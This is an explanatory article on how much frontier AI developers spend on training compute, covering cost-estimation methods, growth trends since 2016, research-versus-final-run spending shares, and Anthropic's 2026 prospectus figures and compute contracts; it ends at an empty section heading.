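# Forecasts of AI training budgets under commercial competition

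## What a training budget is and who pays for it

A training budget is what an AI developer spends on computing power to make its models. It covers the computation used to train each released model and to do the research that comes before it. Budgets for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini range from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, so only a few companies can afford to train models among the most capable of their time. These companies, called frontier developers, sell competing products, and each needs a strong model to keep its customers. Since 2018, forecasters have tried to predict how far spending on training will rise. Their forecasts are used to estimate how capable AI systems will become and how soon, because more computation has generally produced better models.

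### From money to a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, and training is the computation that adjusts those numbers until the model performs well. Training runs on specialised chips, either graphics processors (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia, or equivalents that Google and Amazon design. Thousands of these chips sit in servers connected by a fast network, in a data centre with a large supply of electricity. A developer can buy all this or rent time on it from a cloud company that owns data centres.

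Much of the computing happens before the final training run, which produces the named model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes how developers first run experiments at several scales, generate synthetic data (training material that models produce), test which ideas work, and train models that they never release. The final run starts with pre-training, usually its largest stage, in which the model learns from a huge body of data. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well.

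Once the model is finished, the developer runs it for customers. This is called inference, and it uses the same kind of hardware as training, often the same chips. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, describes its computing power in its stock-market prospectus as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Developers also run their own models internally, for instance to write code, and that inference may serve research. An outsider who knows a company's total compute bill therefore has to guess how much of it went into training. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the split at OpenAI in 2025 at roughly half research and half inference, with a larger share for research in 2024.

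The unit for the size of a run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Denain and Wu turn FLOP into dollars with a short formula:

$$\text{Cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves; chips lose the rest while waiting for data and for other chips. For example, a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a utilization of 25% completes 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour. A hypothetical run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore need about 111 million chip-hours. With 50,000 of these chips, it would take about 93 days, and at a rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $220 million.

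### Four sums that are easy to confuse

News reports and forecasts use "AI spending" for at least four different things.

| Sum | What it counts | When the developer or owner pays |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a final run | Computing power for the single run behind a released model | Over the weeks or months of the run, if rented |
| Yearly research compute | Experiments, data generation and final runs, for all models in development | Over the year |
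| Capital expenditure (capex) | Purchases of long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, for every use | Mostly before the assets do any work |
| Compute commitments | Contracts for computing capacity in future years | Over years, sometimes decades |

Even the cost of a final run can be measured in three ways. The invented run above costs $220 million to a developer that rents. A developer that buys the 50,000 chips must pay their full price at the start, the acquisition cost, but still owns them when the run is over. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts only the value that the hardware loses during the run, plus energy. This is the amortized cost. The paper assumes that existing chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones come onto the market. By its approximation, a 93-day run uses up about 8% of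 the hardware's value, so the buyer needs roughly twelve times the run's amortized hardware cost up front. Rental prices give a third figure, on average about twice the amortized cost. The amortized cost is useful for judging whether a model pays for itself, while the acquisition cost is a better guide to who can enter the business.

The step from one final run to a year of research compute is larger, and its size varies. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, based on models released between 2020 and 2022. Denain and Wu later estimated that final runs took only about 10% to 23% of research compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which implies a multiple of about four to ten. The two ratios don't measure quite the same thing. The later one compares a company's research compute spending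 for a whole year with spending on the final runs of its released models. It also counts dollars rather than compute used, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Still, multiplying a forecast for one run by a fixed factor does not give a reliable research budget.

The budget for a final training run and the total research budget can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, while its projected yearly research compute rose steeply. A larger run would have taken longer, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably chose not to wait because of strong market pressure. If so, competition made the final run smaller and may well have increased the research budget in the same year. A forecast that covered only final runs would have shown a slowdown despite the projected rise in research compute.

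Capex is a worse guide to training spending than its prominence in the news suggests, because it also pays for chips used for many other jobs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, for research and inference combined. Much of the rest runs recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements to show people, or serves cloud customers and smaller AI companies. Capex also appears in the accounts of whoever owns the data centre. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 consists of cloud bills, because Microsoft owned the buildings and the chips. Adding Microsoft's capex to OpenAI's cloud bill would count some of the same hardware twice.

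Compute commitments produce the largest numbers. Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), which reports on the prospectus as amended in November 2026. Of this, $70.7 billion was due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic spent about $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, including the cost of serving customers.

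The total value of such contracts is hard to interpret because their terms vary so much. Some require Anthropic to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, while it can leave a large contract with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice once an initial period ends in early 2027. For the same reason, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against reading an earlier tally of these deals as a measure of fixed liabilities. Companies sign these contracts because capacity at short notice is expensive. The prospectus, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the current price of short-notice capacity "significantly" above that of comparable multi-year contracts. A commitment is thus evidence of how much capacity a company expects to need for everything it does, but it reveals little about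 the size of any one training run.

### Who pays

Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft can pay for training from what their other businesses earn, such as advertising, software, online retail and renting out computing in their data centres. Google and Meta own most of the AI chips they use, and neither has to raise outside money for each new model. Their AI labs have to compete for chips with the rest of the company, and Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind uses slightly less than half of Google's chips. It is harder to tell from outside how much Amazon and Microsoft devote to their own frontier models. Their role in renting computing to other developers is at least as important.

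These four companies are also becoming less able to cover their spending from their own cash flow. According to a June 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, their combined capex with Oracle was on course to exceed the five companies' operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to borrow, raise other outside money or draw on savings.

OpenAI and Anthropic are independent developers with no older business to draw on. They rent nearly all their hardware, paying with revenue from customers and money from investors. Some of those investors are also their suppliers. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, and both, along with Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. So part of what Amazon invests can return to Amazon as rent,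 and a company may help finance the training of a model that competes with its own. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, fits neither type well because it trains its own models in its own data centres and also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Smaller developers, many of them Chinese, spend far less. Epoch AI calls them "compute-poor" and estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Their budgets still matter to the leaders' budgets. A follower can learn from publications, or from a leading model's outputs, which ideas are worth a large run, and so skip some of the failed experiments. If followers can copy cheaply, a leader has less time to earn back what it spent on finding those ideas. There is little evidence that followers save money this way. MiniMax put a larger share of its research compute into final runs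 than OpenAI did, which is consistent with skipping experiments, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

Governments are the remaining type of payer, though for frontier training they are still mostly hypothetical. All five developers in Epoch AI's count of the largest users of AI compute are companies or divisions of companies. A government could pay from taxes or public borrowing, and could do so for reasons unrelated to sales, such as military advantage.

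### Why forecasters ask about spending

The size of a training run is the number of chips, times the computation each completes in an hour, times the number of hours. Developers can extend a run only so far before rivals release their models first. Chips improve at a fairly regular pace, and Epoch AI estimates that the computation a dollar buys has historically grown by about 30% a year. Developers have the most freedom over the number of chips, which is limited by how much they can spend. If training runs are to grow fourfold every year while a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, spending on them has to roughly triple every year.

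No company can keep that up unless somebody expects to profit from it. For this reason, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) name investment as a key potential bottleneck, alongside electrical power supply, in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, their summary of the cost study. A forecast of spending is therefore partly a forecast of what investors and boards will believe about future returns. Competition can affect the size of training runs through those beliefs and the fear of falling behind.

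The amount of computing power a dollar buys varies, however. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% that year, and named purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. When rivals bid for a supply that cannot grow quickly, some of the extra spending only raises the price. A forecast in dollars can therefore be right even if the training run is smaller than the forecaster expected.

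### Two scenarios and the evidence on them

Forecasts of training budgets depend on who is assumed to pay, and the assumptions range from commercial competition to a national project. Under commercial competition, a few well-funded companies each spend what they expect to recover from sales or can raise from investors, and the available chips are divided among them. In a national project, a government pools AI computing power and funds the work on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. A national project could make a larger training run possible both by adding money and by using chips now split among rivals to train one model.

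Several kinds of evidence help show how far competition raises spending. Reconstructions of training costs from chips, hours and prices are more reliable for measuring growth across many models than for estimating the cost of any single one. Company accounts record real payments but seldom separate training from other spending. Economic models can show when rivalry should raise spending, given assumptions about what the winner gains. Researchers can test those models against how companies behave, but two rivals may raise their budgets together simply because both have seen the same opportunity. Researchers can also check old forecasts against what happened, but they can't yet do this for current projections, which are mainly useful for spelling out the power supply, chip production and revenue needed for spending to keep rising.

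## What training runs have cost

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so almost every known figure is an estimate based on chips, hours and prices. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues estimated the costs of 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive to date when it was released. To price the hardware, they collected 142 purchase and rental prices for 24 kinds of chip.

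### From chips to dollars

The calculation starts with chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. When a developer doesn't publish both numbers, Cottier and colleagues derive the chip-hours from the run's FLOP.

The study next estimates the price of an installed chip. The server around a GPU multiplies its price by 1.64 on average, and the network between servers multiplies the result by another 1.23. An Nvidia A100, which sold for about $15,000 in 2020, therefore cost roughly $30,000 once installed. Google had never sold its own chips, called TPUs, so they had no purchase price. For the TPU v4, the study uses about $5,200, the geometric mean of a manufacturing cost of about $2,200 and the $12,100 that a GPU of equal performance would have cost. The higher figure is more than five times the lower one, which makes the cost estimates for Google's models especially uncertain.

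The amortized cost *C* of a final run, which combines the hardware's loss of value with electricity, is then

$$C \approx H \times \left( \frac{P \times 10^{-0.14\,T}}{8760} \times 0.32 + w \times e \right)$$

Here *H* is the number of chip-hours, *P* is the price of an installed chip, and *T* is the number of years between the chip's arrival on the market and the start of the run. The power of ten gives the share of the price left when the run starts, which is 72% after one year and 52% after two. The factor 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the remaining value falls, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. In the last term, *w* is the power in kilowatts that each chip draws, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, and *e* is the price of a kilowatt-hour.

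Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of experiments and staff for four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra, and Meta's OPT-175B. They multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor with a median of 2.2 to include experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning. For staff, they counted the people credited on each model's paper, estimated how much of their time went into the model, and multiplied by the length of the project and a typical yearly pay of $330,000 including shares. The working time is close to a guess, because for every model except Gemini Ultra they used a range of 5% to 80% of a full-time job per person, with a median of 20%.

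### One run at three prices

The three ways of pricing a run give very different costs for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The rental figures below come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, a yearly survey of the field. Cottier and Rahman led the report's work on costs.

| | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Gemini Ultra (December 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | $40 million | $30 million |
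| Cloud rental | $78 million | $191 million |
| Acquisition of the hardware | $800 million | Plotted in a chart, no figure stated |

The two figures for GPT-4, $800 million to buy the hardware and $40 million for the training run, are consistent if OpenAI used A100s for about three months, ending in August 2022. At about $30,600 per installed chip, $800 million buys about 26,000 of them. By the study's dates, A100s had reached buyers about 21 months before such a run began, so the hardware was already worth only 57% of its purchase price, or $455 million. Three months of training uses up about 8% of that value, or $37 million. Electricity brings the total to roughly $40 million, which is a calculated cost and not an amount anyone was billed.

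The rental figure for GPT-4 is about twice the amortized figure because it includes the cloud company's building and staff costs and its profit, which the amortized figure leaves out. Rental costs are also hard to estimate because large customers negotiate prices. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud providers for quotes and found that actual prices can be far below the public list, so they used the discounted rate for a three-year commitment as the closest match.

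Gemini Ultra's rental cost is more than six times its amortized cost. Google made its own chips, so it avoided the markup that Nvidia's customers pay, and by the study's depreciation rule, the TPU v4 had lost about half its value by the time training began. The rental price reflects neither advantage. The two methods therefore rank Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 differently. Gemini Ultra used about 2.4 times as much computation as GPT-4, and its rental cost is higher by the same factor, but its amortized cost is lower. A dollar of Google's training budget buys more computation than a dollar spent by a company that rents, so budgets are a poor guide to which of two rivals trained the larger model.

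Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, according to Stanford HAI. Neither reconstruction of the final run reaches that sum. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4's whole development cost $90 million, before staff and energy, so Altman may have been counting more than the final run. A reconstruction could also be too low, since an individual estimate for a model trained on GPUs is only accurate to within a factor of three or four.

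Reported costs were available to check the study's estimates for only two models. Meta's training log for OPT-175B gives a rate of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or about $2 million. The rental estimate was 25% too low and the amortized estimate 65% too low. BLOOM, a model from a research collaboration, had a grant of about €3 million for the whole project, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy. That suggests a cost of about $1.2 million, between the amortized estimate of $0.8 million and the rental estimate of $2 million. Both methods were within a factor of three for both models, but the models were tiny by later standards, and their developers had published unusually good records.

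### Growth since 2016

Errors in individual estimates matter less for the trend, because an error that affects all models in the same way leaves the growth rate unchanged. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of training a frontier model grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The first version of the study covered 45 models rather than 41 and gave the same growth rate, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Rental prices give almost the same rate, 2.5 times a year, as do acquisition costs. Varying the depreciation rate or training start dates made no significant difference.

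Without the models trained on TPUs, the growth rate of training costs rises to about 3.0 times a year, though only 22 models remain. Google's cheap hardware lowers the average growth rate, and costs have probably risen faster for a developer that buys from Nvidia.

On average, AI chips made up 44% of the amortized cost of a final training run, other server components 29%, networking 17% and electricity 9%. Over the whole development of the four models studied in depth, hardware accounted for 47% to 64% of the cost, staff for 29% to 49% and energy for 2% to 6%. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, and its paper credits 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4. The researchers think 49% is unusually high, partly because Google's hardware was so cheap and partly because many of those contributors may have done very little. Excluding equity pay, the staff share falls to between 19%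 and 33%.

If training costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, a run will cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The lower end of the interval around that growth rate gives about $560 million, and the upper end about $2.3 billion. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that same year.

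Training costs were already climbing steeply years before companies began to compete for chatbot subscribers. The most expensive run of 2017 was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, at about $600,000, and DeepMind had no customers to win with it. Competition may have kept the growth going once the sums became large, but a steady growth rate is not enough to separate its effect from those of cheaper chips, better results from larger models, or richer sponsors.

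### The trend after 2023

Epoch AI has continued to update the dataset, still in 2023 dollars. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, the largest open model of 2024, cost an estimated $50 million to train, slightly more than GPT-4. Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, cost an estimated $500 million. That is 12.5 times GPT-4's cost after 28 months, or growth of about three times a year. At the earlier growth rate of 2.4 times a year, the cost would have reached roughly $300 million. The difference between that figure and Grok 4's estimated cost is smaller than the error in a single estimate.

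In its more detailed account of Grok 4, Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At rents of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour, the median cost is $490 million. Adding depreciation and electricity gives the same figure. This agreement offers limited reassurance because both calculations use the same number of chip-hours, which is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI derived that number from what was known about Grok 3 and from xAI's vague public statements about how far it had scaled up.

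Grok 4 is the last entry in the cost table as it stood in December 2026. In July 2026, it was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table is incomplete, so costs may have kept rising after the summer of 2025. It has no entry for GPT-4.5, GPT-5 or any version of Claude, and its tenfold jump in cost from Llama 3.1 to Grok 4 partly reflects the models missing between them.

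In a separate estimate for GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it in 2024 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives a cost of around $400 million. The cost reaches the billion dollars that Amodei expected for 2024 only if all three inputs are near the top of their ranges, so his forecast was probably too early, at least for OpenAI. The 2024 study's projection of a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027 is harder to judge. At the old growth rate, costs would have risen from Grok 4's level to a billion dollars by about spring 2026. A developer may well have carried out such a run, but Epoch AI's table has no public reconstruction of one.

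### The research around the final run

All these sums leave out the research before the final run. To find the share that final runs take, Denain and Wu used OpenAI's reported spending and the figures MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. They matched each year of spending with the models the company released about a quarter later. The last column below is the product of their two figures.

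| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The tenth of OpenAI's $5 billion that went to final training runs covers all the models it released in the period, including GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo, although GPT-4.5 makes up most of it. The $5 billion is uncertain. Epoch AI based it on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shared with investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The reports gave $3 billion for training, and $1 billion for research compute as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion of research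 compute for 2024. Assuming three years would raise the total to $6 billion and lower the share of final runs to about 8%.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one product, its video model Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that the model cost $18 million, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's share may be too high, since its disclosed spending covers outside computing services but omits research on hardware it owns. With only three companies and errors this large, the ranking among them means little. The finding that final runs accounted for well under half of spending is much more reliable, because it holds for companies whose budgets differ more than twentyfold.

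Developers have a commercial reason to spend on experiments before a large training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, on the need to be sure of an algorithm before placing a large bet on it. The article also describes Grok 4, which learned from more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had made. If they are right, xAI carried out the largest documented final run but had spent too little on finding out how to use it. Competition would then raise budgets for experiments at least as much as the cost of final runs.

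### What the reconstructions miss

Reconstructing the cost of a training run requires the number of chips and the training time, or at least the amount of computation, and developers now publish less of this information than they did in 2020. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their most compute-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. When neither the hardware nor the model size is known, Epoch AI can estimate the computation by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose computation is known. This works badly when a developer has found a more efficient training method. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than the older GPT-4.5, but estimating from benchmark scores alone could easily have led to the opposite conclusion.

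Growing secrecy also changes the sample. The trend up to 2023 is based on the largest models of each period. After that, it can include only models for which enough information has been revealed to estimate the cost, so a single company that discloses more than others can set the apparent frontier, as xAI has done since July 2025.

Cost estimates are also weak for post-training, the training that follows pre-training. For OpenAI's reasoning models of 2024, such as o1, Epoch AI could only assume that post-training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used for the underlying model. For other updates to GPT-4o, it assumed 1% to 100%. These wide ranges hardly affected the 2024 total, which GPT-4.5 dominated, but they matter more for a model like GPT-5, where OpenAI put more of its effort into post-training. Epoch AI explains that scaling up post-training takes a lot of testing and carefully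 made data, and most of that cost falls outside the final run. The cost of each unit of compute is also uncertain. Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently, and Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. Halving the utilization doubles the estimated cost of the stage.

Cottier and colleagues found that plausible changes to the depreciation rate moved their cost estimates by 10% to 15%, whereas chip-hours alone could be wrong by a factor of three. But they assumed that chips lose value steadily, and GPU rents rose in 2026. Older chips probably held their value better than they assumed, so their method would overstate the amortized cost of a 2026 run, while the price of renting the same chips went up.

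Company accounts avoid several of these problems because total spending includes experiments and post-training, even when nobody can count the chips. Anthropic spent a reported $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending.

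## Which developers can pay

Until October 2026, most of what outsiders knew about the finances of independent American frontier developers came from leaks and press reports. On 26 October, Anthropic filed an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A company must publish this prospectus before selling shares to the US public. Amendments in November added third-quarter results, a total for its compute contracts and a price range for the shares.

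### Anthropic's accounts

In the filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Its compute and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, of which $2.38 billion went on serving customers. The filing gives no separate figure for training. Tom's Hardware subtracted the serving costs and up to $640 million for free use of Claude, and estimated that at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the $8.95 billion, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. How much of this was training is unknown.

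Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. If Epoch AI's figure of $4.1 billion for training that year is right, training made up slightly more than half of the compute and infrastructure spending.

By mid-2026, Anthropic's customers were paying for its research compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of the year after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, up from 2 cents a year earlier. That comes to about $10.7 billion, well above the estimated $5.9 billion it spent on compute for research and internal use. After other costs, such as staff, Anthropic still had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, but it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

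In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but it made an operating loss of $567 million. The prospectus, as Rijo quotes it, attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation matching programme. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Subtracting the first half from the nine-month total gives a compute bill of about $9.9 billion for the quarter, more than for the whole first half. Revenue per dollar of compute had risen from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.70. Jay Goldberg, an analyst quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), expects Anthropic to return to profit within a quarter or two and then make losses again.

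The net loss for the nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but little of it was money spent. About $94.3 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. These became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss for the company.

Anthropic had $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, and $131.9 billion at the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. On 17 November, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still offered 825 million shares in its IPO at $70 to $78 each. Orders reached nearly seven times the supply, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO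 At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, and the company and its founders eventually sold 1,127 million shares at $83.

Anthropic (2026) announced at closing that the public sale had raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company. The lower figure in some reports, $81.3 billion, excludes shares that the banks had an option to buy. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all business partners that supply chips or computing capacity, bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately.

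This gives Anthropic about $250 billion when added to its September holdings, before fees and anything it has spent since. A $1 billion final training run would use 0.4% of that. Investors may be less generous next time, though, because the shares closed at $82.79 on 25 November, just below the price buyers had paid.

### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic ran short of computing power in late 2025 and went on to sign dozens of contracts, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. The published totals for these contracts vary by more than a factor of two, mainly because they count different things:

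- **$417 billion** is Bloomberg's figure, reported by Hindustan Times, for commitments that Anthropic has made since the end of 2025.
- **About $450 billion** covers cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years. It comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report on a draft prospectus, quoted by thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.
- **At least $518 billion** is the spending over a decade that Reuters found in an earlier confidential draft. About 80% of it was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK.
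- **$782 billion to $807 billion** is Tom's Hardware's own sum of the deals named in the October filing, which left the total blank. MarketWatch's separate estimate has the same upper limit.
- **$895.4 billion**, later **$900.9 billion**, is Anthropic's own total in the November amendments.

The Tom's Hardware total mixes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft with maximum payments to SpaceXAI and Nscale, a data-centre company. It also includes $161.2 billion in rent for equipment from Broadcom and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for Google-designed chips due from 2028. Anthropic's own total excludes agreements without a fixed amount, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts at another $150 billion to $175 billion. Without such agreements, the named deals come to roughly $640 billion. About $250 billion of Anthropic's total must therefore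 come from contracts it did not describe individually, unless it counted the named deals differently.

The largest contracts are hard to leave. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $47.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. It can withdraw only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach. It can leave the Broadcom leases only on default. Nscale bills only for capacity it has delivered. Lambda, another cloud company, has a $41.3 billion contract, and either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not secure its building in time. The SpaceXAI contract, worth up to $120.5 billion, is much easier to end, with a 90-day notice period.

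Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as the supplier obtaining finance and permits, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Only about $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion falls due by September 2027. The SpaceXAI contract alone, at its full rate of $3.1 billion a month, would cost $18.6 billion from April to September 2027. The $213.8 billion therefore probably leaves out some payments that Anthropic could still avoid.

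About $451.6 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in about $290 billion over that period. That revenue and the $250 billion from its reserves and the share sale would cover the contracts and leave about $20 billion a year for staff, partner fees and other expenses. So Anthropic can probably pay even if its earlier growth doesn't continue, but it has little room for a fall in revenue. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said early in 2026 that a developer buying capacity years ahead could go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold in a year when it had planned for tenfold.

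These contracts may also affect how much Anthropic spends on training. Because Anthropic must pay for the capacity whether or not it is used, its researchers can use any chips that customers don't need at almost no extra cost. Disappointing sales could therefore lead to larger training runs for a while, though they would also make the next contract harder to finance.

### OpenAI and the companies with older businesses

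OpenAI has postponed its share sale, so it has no public filing to compare with Anthropic's. Its audited accounts for 2025 leaked to the writer Ed Zitron, and the *Financial Times* verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that the accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, which roughly fits press reports, cited by Epoch AI, that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year.

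OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The news site Your AI Reference (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. If investors pay the whole sum, it would cover that compute bill more than twice. OpenAI can therefore afford very large training runs, but it relied on investors for most of its spending in 2025.

Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft now spend most of the profits from their older businesses on data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the capex of the largest cloud and data-centre companies is growing by about 70% a year, and that worldwide capex on AI will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026. Even companies this rich are raising outside money. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and Meta sought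 up to $95 billion in October.

None of the four discloses what it spends on frontier models, and chip counts give only a rough idea. Epoch AI estimates that Google had chips equivalent to about 4 million Nvidia H100s in operation at the end of 2025. If Google DeepMind used slightly less than half of them, it had about as much computing power as OpenAI, which had the equivalent of 1.7 million. Renting that much would have cost DeepMind about as much as OpenAI's $16 billion, though Google's own chips are cheaper. Meta owned the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s and probably used about half for its frontier models. No comparable estimate exists for Amazon's or Microsoft's own frontier models.

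SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX, raised about $86 billion in a share sale in June 2026. Its other large source of money is rent from a competitor, Anthropic, which agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. The expanded contract could bring in about $37 billion a year at its full rate. But Colossus 1 held more than half of the computing power in SpaceXAI's two main data centres at the end of 2025. Leasing it out therefore gives SpaceXAI money for future training but leaves it with fewer chips until it finishes expanding Colossus 2.

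The best-documented Chinese developers spend much less. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent well under $250 million on research compute in a year, across all their models. Alibaba and ByteDance have profitable businesses and could probably afford far more, but neither publishes a training budget. US export controls have also limited the chips they can buy.

| Developer | Source of money | Yearly sum | Quality of the evidence |
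|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers, investors, suppliers, lenders | $18.8 billion on all compute in nine months of 2026 | High: prospectus, though the 2026 results are unaudited |
| OpenAI | Investors, customers | $16 billion on compute in 2025, $50 billion expected in 2026 | Medium: press reports and testimony |
| Google | Advertising and cloud profits, new outside capital | Perhaps about $16 billion for DeepMind in 2025, at rental prices | Low: inferred from chip counts |
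| Meta | Advertising profits, new outside capital | Probably less than OpenAI in 2025 | Low: inferred from chip counts |
| Amazon and Microsoft | Profits from cloud, software and retail | Unknown for their own models | High for ability to pay, very low for training |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX's share sale, rent from Anthropic | Unknown for training; up to $37 billion a year in rent received | Medium for income, low for training |
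| MiniMax and Z.ai | Investors, customers | $141 million and $216 million on research compute | Medium: company disclosures covering different periods |

### How developers finance computing power

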